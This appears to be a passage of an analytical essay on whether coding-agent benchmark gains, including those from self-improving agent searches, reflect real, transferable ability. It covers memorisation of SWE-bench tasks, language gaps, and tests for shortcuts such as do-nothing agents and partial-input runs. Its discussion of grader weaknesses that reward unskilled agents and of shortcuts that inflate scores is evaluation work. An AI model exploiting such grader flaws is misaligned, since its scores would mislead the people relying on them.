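Scores vary somewhat when the same search is repeated. Zhang and colleagues ran the six-language search on Polyglot three times and got a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That is fairly stable, but a difference of two or three points between one Python-only search and one six-language search would be weak evidence that either is better.

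The prompt adds another complication. In the Polyglot searches, o1's instructions said that the agent "needs to deal with different languages" and named all six. If the Python-only search used the same instructions, they may have steered o1 away from Python-specific proposals even though every task was in Python. A developer who tunes an agent on SWE-bench Verified gets no such reminder about other languages.

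Starting with a crude agent also makes general improvements more likely. If the agent's editor can't change one line without rewriting the whole file, fixing that will help everywhere, and a search should find that fix first. A scaffold that people have polished for a year has fewer such faults, so the remaining gains are smaller, and a larger share of them may well be specific to the benchmark. No experiment here tests this, but it's a reason to be cautious about applying the results to mature agents.

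### The Mendel Gödel Machine outside Polyglot

The Mendel Gödel Machine follows the same basic approach but gives the model more evidence before each change. It may show the model two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or attempts by two agents at the same task. Liu and colleagues compare it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that examines one failure at a time.

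Their Polyglot search used 60 exercises in all six languages, so it doesn't test whether gains on Python carry over. It does show whether an agent that evolved on a mixture ended up lopsided. On the full benchmark, the final agent's results were very even:

| Language | Solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 33 of 34 | 97.1% |
| C++ | 25 of 26 | 96.2% |
| JavaScript | 46 of 49 | 93.9% |
| Go | 36 of 39 | 92.3% |
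| Java | 43 of 47 | 91.5% |
| Rust | 27 of 30 | 90.0% |

Python scores highest, but Rust would have matched it with two more exercises solved. Liu and colleagues see the similar scores as support for their view that the search found improvements that work in any language. This is plausible, but a pass rate above 90% leaves little room for languages to differ. These are also final scores, so we would need the starting agent's score in each language to tell whether the search helped some more than others.

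In more demanding tests, they ran the agents from the Polyglot searches, without further changes, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 60 from SWE-bench Pro. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B throughout, so a change of model can't explain these results.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (60) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
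| SWE-bench Pro (60) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The Mendel agent gained 42.4 points on Polyglot, the benchmark used in the search. It gained 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro, which are 31% and 24% of its Polyglot gain. The Huxley agent gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but it kept only 6% of that gain on SWE-bench Multilingual and got worse on SWE-bench Pro. Someone who saw only the Polyglot scores would think both searches had been very successful.

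These numbers are rough because there were only 60 tasks. The Mendel agent gained eight tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual, with a standard error of about 9 points, and six tasks on SWE-bench Pro, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent searches, so nobody knows how often a second search would produce an agent that transfers as well. Scores rose on both benchmarks, which makes it fairly likely that at least some of the improvement is real.

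Language is probably not the main reason that two thirds or more of the gain was lost, because most tasks in the SWE-bench Multilingual sample are in languages that Polyglot also covers. A better explanation is the three changes that the search made in turn to the agent's code. First, the agent has to read the existing files and tests before writing anything. It then has to write a plan with the exact names, method signatures and error messages it finds there. Finally, it runs the tests, feeds the output back to the model and repairs its solution, up to five times.

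A scaffold that depends on informative tests is extremely well suited to Polyglot, whose Exercism exercises come with tests that specify nearly everything about the expected solution, down to the wording of error messages. In a SWE-bench task, the agent doesn't have access to the tests that decide the result while it works. It can read and run the older tests, but these passed before the bug was fixed and often don't cover it. The scaffold therefore gets much less information from the tests there, in Python or in any other language.

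Liu and colleagues state that agents had no access to private tests during the search, so the agent presumably runs whatever tests its copy of the exercise contains. If these are close to the grader's tests, five rounds of repair also give it an advantage over models on the public leaderboard, which see test results only once. Repairing code against tests is still a good habit. It would help a team that writes its tests before its code on most of its work, but it would help a team that mostly receives vague bug reports much less. Most of this gain seems to depend on having good tests, which can't be seen by counting the languages in which the agent improved.

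Splitting the results of the existing runs by language could show more about whether gains carry over. By my count, 23 of the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual are in PHP, Ruby or C, none of which Polyglot includes. If the gain on these tasks were about as large as on the other 37, that would be real, though noisy, evidence that the agent's improvements extend to languages not used in its search.

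Liu and colleagues also evolved an agent on SWE-bench Verified, and they warn that a mostly Python benchmark may lead an agent to overfit to Python idioms, test frameworks or repository layouts. They tested the agent's scaffold with two other models, and its advantage held up well. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, it raised the pass rate from 45.0% to 75.0%. But those tests used the same 60 Python tasks, so they show that the scaffold can help other models, but not whether it would help with other languages.

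### When a gain comes with losses elsewhere

Some gains only shrink on new tasks, but sometimes an agent gets worse at other work, as the Huxley agent may have done on SWE-bench Pro. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports many such losses, but its evidence is about different skills, not programming languages.

In one experiment, an agent could rewrite its own scaffold, retrain its own model, or do both, over up to ten rounds of three hours each. The starting agent was Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal scaffold. In some runs it got only a broad goal, such as better reasoning, and in others it could choose its own direction. It was never told which benchmarks would be used to measure the result, and it received no scores from them. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition math problems), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and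 a sample of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA.

| Goal of the run | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Left open | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | +4.0 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| Use of tools | +5.0 | +16.7 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Knowledge | −12.2 | +13.4 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

In the knowledge run, the agent improved by 6.0 points on factual questions but lost 12.2 points on science questions, which also depend on knowledge. Each change is more than twice its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The Terminal-Bench figures are weaker evidence, because a difference of 2.2 points there is only two tasks.

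Qu and colleagues also ran each goal with an outside agent making the changes, using GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Across all 12 runs and four benchmarks, the score fell in 25 of 48 comparisons, rose in 18 and stayed the same in 5. Every run, including those with the stronger models, scored lower on at least one benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol and an open goal, the agent got worse on all four. The largest drop was 16.6 points, on AIME.

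Such losses can't be a result of benchmark exploitation here, because these runs received no benchmark scores. Many changes help with some tasks and hurt with others. For example, an instruction to reason at length may help a model with a science question but lead it to reject a correct answer it would otherwise have given to a factual one. In the open-ended run, the agent changed only its scaffold, so a scaffold change alone can raise one score by 8.0 points and lower another by 4.8. In the knowledge run, the agent also retrained the model, so either change could have caused the loss.

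For a Python benchmark, this means that s in the formula can be negative even if nobody has used a trick. A developer who accepts every change that helps on SWE-bench Verified will sometimes accept one that makes the agent worse elsewhere, because the benchmark has no tasks that would reveal the loss.

### The same language and project, but different work

Coding has its own version of this problem, and it can arise without leaving Python. Shibaev and colleagues reasoned that if training on records of agents resolving issues makes a model better at programming, the benefit should be visible on other tasks in Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. So they took one version of Django from 2022 and made three sets of tasks from it:

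- In method generation, the model sees a file from which they have removed the body of one method, along with a description of what the method does, and has to write the missing body.
- In method completion, it sees the file up to the middle of a method and has to write the rest.
- In program repair, it sees a file with one broken method and the error report from Django's tests, and has to find the method and correct it.

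Each set has 359 test tasks, and an answer counts as correct if it passes Django's own tests. For a more distant comparison, Shibaev and colleagues added 341 recent LiveCodeBench problems, which are self-contained algorithmic tasks that models usually solve in Python.

They tested seven publicly available models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench and compared each with the model it started from. Most of the seven derive from the 7- or 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The extra training brought limited or no gains on the Django tasks and on LiveCodeBench.

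To check that the problem wasn't peculiar to SWE-bench, Shibaev and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder separately on each kind of Django task, using 3,180 examples. They put related classes on the same side of the train-test split so that the test methods weren't near copies of the training ones. The models that learned one task didn't improve on the other two, or on LiveCodeBench. Practice at completing Django methods apparently doesn't make a model better at repairing them, even though both tasks use the same code and the same tests.

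The training and tests were all in Python, so the narrowness here is in the type of task, not the language. If the models had learned Python tricks, those tricks should have worked on Django's methods too. They seem to have learned the routine of resolving an issue by finding the right files, running commands, and submitting a patch. That routine might carry over quite well to issues in Java or Rust. SWE-bench Multilingual would be the natural way to test this, since it keeps the type of task and changes the language.

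To separate the effect of learning Python tricks from that of learning to resolve issues, a researcher would need four sets of tasks: issues and isolated methods in Python, and the same two kinds in another language. An agent that had learned Python tricks would do better on both Python sets, and one that had learned to resolve issues would do better on both sets of issues. SWE-bench Verified and the Django tasks provide only the two Python sets, so a researcher using them alone can't tell how the agent would do in another language.

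The models may have learned more than these results suggest. Shibaev and colleagues ran the tests without a scaffold, to measure the models alone, so the models had to answer in a single turn. But all seven had learned to work over many turns, running commands and reading the output. A model that had become better at investigating faulty code would have had no chance to show it. The training may also have made the models worse at giving a direct answer in the requested form, which could offset a real improvement.

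Recall may also affect the scores. Django's code has been public for many years, so the original methods were very likely in the base models' training data. Further training can weaken recall of them, which could lower a model's score on method completion even if its ability to program stayed the same or improved. The split between training and test methods doesn't rule this out, because it only controls which methods were in the later training.

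Each model attempted each task once, with the randomness in its output switched off. The results are therefore repeatable, but a different set of 359 methods could easily move a score by 2 or 3 points. More convincingly, the same lack of transfer appears both in the models that Shibaev and colleagues trained and in models from several other groups.

The base models are also small and fairly old, and their additional training focused on one type of task. Developers of leading models train on many kinds of coding work at once and usually report results on a wider range of benchmarks. Shibaev and colleagues accept these broader results as stronger evidence of real progress. So I expect this narrowness to be worst in research models trained on SWE-bench-style data and tested on little else, and considerably milder in the models most programmers use.

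## When an agent scores higher on Python, how can a shortcut be told from other causes?

Suppose an agent solves 50% of a set of Python issues but only 19% of a set of issues in other languages. Python-only tools in the scaffold could produce this gap. But the model may instead remember the Python tasks from its training data, or know Python better than the other languages, or the Python tasks may be easier. All of these could be true at once, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

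### Memorised tasks

Contamination is a known risk with SWE-bench Verified. One way to test for recall is to withhold the information a model needs to solve a task properly and see whether it still succeeds. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the project's name, but none of its files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the real fix.

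| Tasks | Number | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | below 53% |

The seven outside projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are probably about as common in training data as SWE-bench's own projects. About a quarter of the issues in these sets reveal the file path, but models still scored highest on SWE-bench Verified when Liang and colleagues excluded those issues.

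They conclude that models have memorized both particular tasks and the projects as a whole. For file names, memory of the projects seems to matter more, because moving from SWE-bench Verified to newer issues in the same projects lowers both ends of the range by only 8 to 10 points. A model that has memorized where Django's form fields are defined can use that on any Django issue, as an engineer who works on Django can. The newer issues are an imperfect control because most were created after the SWE-bench dataset but not necessarily after the models were trained.

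Another test by Liang and colleagues gives better evidence that models remember particular solutions. They deleted the functions that the real fix changes and asked the model to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appear in the real code. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. In this test, knowing the project gave little advantage on new issues.

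They also gave models the lines just before each change and let them continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These figures are harder to interpret because they aren't compared with results on other tasks, and a short change may be easy to guess.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar file-finding test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with issues from five other Python projects in a dataset named BeetleBox, and with two batches of 2025 issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. In one version the models saw only the issue, and in the other they also saw a list of the project's files. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

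| Tasks | Issue only: found every file | Issue only: found at least one | With file list: found every file | With file list: found at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

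Prathifkumar and colleagues report that the models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified, and six times better at finding the edited files when given only the issue. Both figures measure locating files, not fixing issues, and both depend on requiring the model to find every file. On BeetleBox, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one file far more often than it found all of them, which suggests that fixes there tend to involve more files. If one correct file is enough, the two models do 1.6 to 2.4 times better on SWE-bench Verified in the issue-only version. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the file list, it did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified.

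Neither of these studies shows how much memory adds to the pass rate. An agent that can search the project will often find the right file anyway, so being much better at guessing files may help it solve only a few more tasks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the tasks and measured pass rates on them directly. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example), changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same. All the agents used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

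| Model | Original | Fully disguised | Change | Change from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 | −6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 | not tested |

The largest drop, 14.4 points, was on the 300 tasks for which Chen and colleagues had found the strongest signs of leakage. For the models that attempted all 500 tasks, the drops were 6.0 to 11.2 points.

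Some of this may not be due to memory. Code in which a database query is named a "ledger" is harder to follow even for someone who has never seen the original. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder.

I don't think this settles it, because the pass rate had little room to fall. If the disguise had reduced GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the rate would have fallen by about 4 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 5 points, treating the two results as independent samples). The number of actions the agent took is more persuasive evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified, but only 8% more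 on the newer issues. Most of the extra actions on SWE-bench Verified went into exploring the project, as one would expect if the disguise kept the agent from recognizing code it knew.

The three studies differ on what the models remember. Prathifkumar and colleagues think the models remember the benchmark's tasks, since general knowledge of open-source code should also have helped on other popular projects. But their study included no newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects. Liang and colleagues tested such issues and found that models kept most of their advantage in naming files. Chen and colleagues found that rewording the issue lowered scores by only 0 to 2.0 points, while renaming the code had a large effect. This suggests knowledge of the projects more than recall triggered by an issue's exact wording. However, Liang and colleagues' test with deleted functions suggests that models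 also remember some solutions.

Almost all of this happened within Python, which matters when interpreting a gap between languages. Liang and colleagues included 75 C# tasks, and the models did worse on them than on SWE-bench Verified. But the models also did worse on Python issues from projects outside SWE-bench. Someone who compared only SWE-bench Verified with the C# tasks might blame the language for a drop that comes mostly from moving away from SWE-bench's famous projects.

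### Familiarity with the language

Newer and less well-known tasks reduce the influence of memory, so they better show how well models know each language. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected over 32,000 tasks in 20 languages, mainly for training agents. They tested seven models on 60 tasks in each of five languages, with three attempts per task. All ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose simple design leaves little room for Python-only tools. The table gives the average pass rate for two of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

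| Language | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1% (24.0–48.3) | 20.6% (10.9–30.3) |
| Rust | 28.9% (18.4–39.4) | 21.7% (12.6–30.7) |
| JavaScript | 26.7% (16.0–37.3) | 24.4% (14.6–34.3) |
| Scala | 19.4% (11.0–27.9) | 7.2% (2.3–12.2) |
| Go | 15.0% (7.3–22.7) | 11.1% (4.8–17.5) |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.1 points higher in Python than in Go. The standard error of that difference is about 7.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's lead in Python over Rust and JavaScript could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher in Rust and JavaScript than in Python, but those differences were also smaller than the noise. A large gap between Python and another language can therefore arise in a scaffold that doesn't favour Python, and its size depends on the model.

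The gap between Python and Go scores also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If one success in three attempts is enough, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 36.7% of the Python tasks and 25.0% of the Go tasks, and the gap falls from 21.1 to 11.7 percentage points. It narrows because extra attempts let the model solve quite a few more Go tasks but hardly any more Python tasks. Part of the gap therefore comes from Go tasks that the model can solve, but not reliably.

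Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench++*, tested nine models on 1,782 tasks in 11 languages, using SWE-agent. They counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the averages above. The last column gives the share of candidate tasks for which their automated system built a working project and ran its tests.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Candidates that survived set-up |
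|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 57.3% | 30.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% (C), 11% (C++) |
| C# | 55.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 10% |
| Ruby | 53.0% | 40.5% | 35.0% | 38% |
| PHP | 42.9% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Java | 39.8% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 27% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 34.7% | 33.7% | 31.6% | 39% (JavaScript), 40% (TypeScript) |
| Python | 34.3% | 43.6% | 36.4% | 41% |
| Go | 28.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 41% |
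| Rust | 22.9% | 22.9% | 11.4% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues say that models are generally stronger in Python and Java, probably because these languages are common in training data. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Python ranks seventh of the nine language groups. Claude scores 23 points higher in C and C++ than in Python, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

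Some of these results by language may rest on fewer tasks than Wang and colleagues state. Weighting Claude Sonnet 4.5's results by the number of tasks in each language gives an overall rate of 41.0%, but the paper reports 36.2%. The PHP rates for all nine models also look like fractions of 14 tasks, although the stated sample has 100.

Even so, the two benchmarks together make it hard to explain the gaps by familiarity alone. In SWE-rebench V2, six of the seven models did better in Rust than in Go, and the seventh did equally well in both. In SWE-Bench++, most models did worse in Rust than in Go. The two benchmarks tested mostly different models, but if models knew one of these languages better, they should generally do better in it on both benchmarks. The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the reversal.

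### Languages that agents hardly know

Better evidence about familiarity comes from giving agents the same problems in different languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes a test in which six agents had to solve 80 short exercises, such as sorting numbers, in four deliberately strange languages. Models solve these exercises almost perfectly in Python or JavaScript. One of the strange languages was Brainfuck, in which a program is a string of single-character commands that move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change their contents. The agents could run their programs before submitting them, and had three submissions per problem.

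The six agents' reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses familiar Python projects, differ by at most 6.6 points, but their average scores in the strange languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest average, has a reported score of 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The strange languages are also awkward by design, so lack of practice isn't the only cause of a low score.

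The strongest agents often got around the problem by metaprogramming, or writing a program in a familiar language that generates code in the unfamiliar one. On one exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python, the model could name memory cells and reuse pieces of code instead of keeping track of everything itself, as it must when writing Brainfuck directly.

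To measure how much this helped, Sharma and colleagues banned it in some runs and changed the language of the generating program in others. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 27 | 29 |
| With a Python program | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript program | 63 | 77 |
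| With a Rust program | 55 | 79 |

The agents therefore didn't need Python in particular, only some language they knew well.

An agent can score well in a held-out language, one that its developers never used, and still depend on Python. It may do most of its work in Python and only convert the result. If it writes Python programs that generate its Brainfuck code, for example, a tool that checks Python syntax would raise its Brainfuck score too, by catching mistakes in those programs. An evaluator would see a gain in both languages and conclude that the tool is general, even though it only checks Python.

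A weaker agent's score can overstate its ability. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the strategy, it solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, the same number as before. With a library of Python code for building Brainfuck generators, it solved 64. If a developer added this library to a scaffold, the agent would seem much better at Brainfuck, though most of the improvement would come from Python code someone else had written. The benefit also depends on the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

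Agents probably generate code this way less often when they fix ordinary Go or Rust issues, since they know these languages fairly well and have to change existing files. They may still use Python scripts to edit files or search a project. An evaluator can check the records of a run to see which programs the agent wrote. Prohibiting metaprogramming tests the agent's ability in the language more directly, but it also excludes a skill that a user may well want.

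### Unequal difficulty

Sharma and colleagues could use the same exercises in every language because the exercises don't depend on existing code. An issue is tied to a particular codebase. A bug in Django's database code won't also exist in a Go web framework, so a multilingual benchmark built from issues has to use different ones for each language. Even if it collects them all by the same procedure, the tasks may differ quite a bit in difficulty from one language to another.

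The procedure for selecting projects often varies between languages as well. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues required projects in common languages such as Python, Java and Go to have at least 25 GitHub stars, a sign of popularity, and 15 closed issues. They lowered this to 10 stars and one closed issue for rarer languages, because otherwise too few projects would have qualified. Smaller projects may have simpler code but also vaguer issues and weaker tests, so it is hard to say which group of languages this favours.

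Automated set-up also affects which tasks are included. In SWE-Bench++, 41% of the Python candidates passed this stage, but only about one in ten of those in C, C++ and C# did. The projects that passed in these three languages are presumably the easiest to build, and may also be easier for an agent to work on. This could partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so well in these languages. It can't be the whole explanation, because Grok Code Fast 1 did badly on the same C and C++ tasks, and scores on Rust were low even though few Rust candidates passed either.

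Unfair tasks can also cause a score gap between languages. Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that require a function name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. They used automatic labels to sort tasks into sound and faulty, then compared the two groups, matched by language and size of change. With three attempts per task, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the sound tasks and 6% of the faulty ones. If 20% of a benchmark's Python tasks and 50% of its Go tasks were faulty, a model with these solve rates would score 28.4% in Python and 20.0% in Go, although it is equally good at both.

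Researchers can match tasks across languages on features they can count. Liang and colleagues checked that their C# projects had about as many files as those in SWE-bench Verified (717 and 764 on average) and that the issues were of roughly similar length. This rules out project size and issue length as explanations for a higher Python score, but tasks that match on both can still differ greatly in difficulty.

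### Comparing gains instead of scores

Because the tasks are unmatched, a single agent's scores can't show whether it has a Python-specific advantage. A comparison of two agents can get around much of the problem. One is a baseline, and the other is the same agent with a single change, such as a new search tool. Both use the same model, attempt the same tasks and get the same number of attempts. The language-specific part of the change is then

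L = (gain on Python tasks) − (gain on tasks in other languages)

Economists use the same calculation, under the name "difference in differences", to estimate the effect of a policy that applies in one region but not in another. Here is an example with made-up scores for the agent at the start of this section:

| | Python | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
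| Changed agent | 50% | 19% | 31 points |
| Gain | +10 | −1 | 11 points |

The changed agent scores 31 points higher on Python than on other languages, while the baseline agent scores 20 points higher. The change therefore accounts for only 11 points of the gap. The other 20 may come from memorization, familiarity or easier tasks. The 11-point estimate holds whichever of these is responsible, as long as they affect both agents equally.

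L replaces (1 − s)g in the previous section's formula for an all-Python benchmark, so inflation = (1 − p)L, where p is the share of a user's work that is in Python. With L = 11 and p = 0.4, inflation is 6.6 points. The benchmark shows a gain of 10 points, but the user gains 10 points only on the 40% of their work in Python and loses 1 point on the rest. Their average gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points.

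A positive L doesn't prove that the change is a shortcut, since a useful Python search tool would also produce one. A trick that exploits the grader equally in every language, meanwhile, has an L of zero. Published evidence of this kind is scarce for coding agents. The closest example is the Darwin Gödel Machine's search that used only Python exercises, but its samples were too small to detect a modest L.

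### What the comparison can't remove

The calculation assumes that a one-point gain means the same at every score, which fails near 0% and 100%. An agent that already solves 95% of the Python tasks can gain at most 5 points on them, however good the new tool is. Near 0%, a large relative improvement can add few points. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 145 additional records of solved tasks, its score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 5 to 11 out of 300, which more than doubled the number of tasks solved but added only 2 percentage points.

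Floor and ceiling effects can therefore create an L out of nothing. Suppose a change multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 in every language, where the odds are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it:

| Baseline | After the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | +2.3 |
| 20% | 27.3% | +7.3 |
| 40% | 50.0% | +10.0 |
| 80% | 85.7% | +5.7 |
| 95% | 96.6% | +1.6 |

With baselines of 40% in Python and 5% elsewhere, L would be 7.7 points, even though the change has nothing to do with Python. With baselines of 95% and 40%, it would be −8.4 points. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with odds to check whether the conclusion still holds. It does in the example of the two agents, because the Python score rose while the score in other languages fell, and rescaling can't reverse the direction of either change.

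Memorization can also raise L if the change to the agent makes memorized answers more useful. Suppose a new step has the model guess the faulty file from the issue before it opens anything. This would probably help on SWE-bench Verified, where models often know the answer, and help much less on new issues in any language. L would be positive because the model remembers the tasks, not because they are in Python. Testing on new Python issues can separate the two causes. If the changed agent gained 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2 on new Python issues but lost 1 in other languages, L would be 11 points, of which only 3 would be due to Python and the other 8 to SWE-bench Verified. A difference in task type can mislead in the same way, for instance if the Python tasks are mostly bug fixes and the others mostly new features.

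L also combines the errors of four scores. With 60 tasks in each group, as in SWE-rebench V2, the 11 points in the example would have a standard error of about 11.6 points if the four scores were independent.

Finally, the baseline may also contain Python-specific parts. If both agents check Python syntax with flake8, as SWE-agent does, comparing them won't show how much the check contributes to the original 20-point gap. To measure that, the evaluator would have to remove the check from the baseline and run both sets of tasks again.

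## Which tests reveal a shortcut?

Comparing gains between languages works best when an evaluator already suspects a particular shortcut, such as a search tool that favours Python. Often evaluators have no specific suspicion, and some tests that take less effort can help them identify a possible shortcut. The published results below concern benchmark weaknesses other than Python-only tricks, so it is partly an inference that the same tests would expose a language-specific heuristic.

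### Agents that should fail

The simplest test is to run an agent that can't have the skill being tested and see what it scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A customer asks for something, such as a refund, and the agent has to follow the company's rules and update a database where necessary. An agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

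An agent can pass some of the tasks by doing nothing, because those tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, but the grader only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it has. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because in a few tasks the grader accepts any reply that contains a certain string, which can be as short as "4".

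Repeating the runs doesn't expose the do-nothing agent. If a benchmark counts a task only when an agent solves it on every attempt, a real agent's score tends to fall as the number of attempts grows. The do-nothing agent stays at 38% because it behaves the same way every time.

If a do-nothing agent scores high, the grader is giving credit without skill. The GPT-4o agent may still have earned its points through skill, by refusing the impossible requests for the right reasons. An evaluator would have to read its replies or score the impossible tasks separately to find out.

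A low score from a trivial agent proves less than a high one. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that does nothing must score 0%, because the tests that failed because of the bug still fail without a patch, but the grader can still accept wrong patches. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, the scores of leading agents fell by roughly 11 to 17 points. The 0% also doesn't show whether a Python trick could raise the score of a more active agent. Still, testing a trivial agent takes so little effort that there is little excuse for leaving it out. At least seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, including SWE-bench Verified, came without a result for any trivial agent.

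A related test withholds part of the input. It became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Researchers trained systems on only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. These systems did far better than chance because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in them, such as the word "not" in many contradictions.

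Zeng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SearchQA, which is supposed to measure how well a model answers questions from search results. They removed all the search results and graded the answers on their meaning:

| Model | With search results | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84.2% | 81.9% | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 90.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 90.7% | +0.9 |

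The search results helped on only 126 of the 1,400 questions. For those questions, the results came from question-bank websites and contained both the clue and the answer. So SearchQA mostly measures what these models already know. A much better way of using search results would produce almost no gain on it, and a large gain probably comes from some other change.

Liang and colleagues' file-naming experiment from the previous section was a partial-input test for coding agents, because the models saw the issue but none of the code. An evaluator could easily run other versions, for example by removing the description from each Aider Polyglot exercise but leaving the test file. The score would indicate how much of the solution the tests give away, and so how much a scaffold built around running tests can benefit.

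These tests can miss a shortcut because a model that sees partial input for the first time can use only the clues it already knows. Without an evolved skill, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never chose the always-correct option in LiveMathematicianBench, so showing it the options without the question would probably not have exposed the flaw. The 2018 researchers trained their systems on the partial input, so the systems could learn the clues. The equivalent for agents is to run agent evolution with part of the input missing. If the score on held-out tasks still rises, the search has found a regularity that doesn't depend on the missing part. This costs about as much as an ordinary search, so it makes more sense for benchmark developers than for someone comparing two agents.

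### Scores by group

An overall pass rate can hide a loss in one part of the benchmark. To find it, an evaluator sorts the tasks into groups before the run, for instance by language, project or type of task, and reports a pass rate for each group together with the number of tasks and an interval. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 30% on 60 tasks, this is 5.9 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 18% to 42%.

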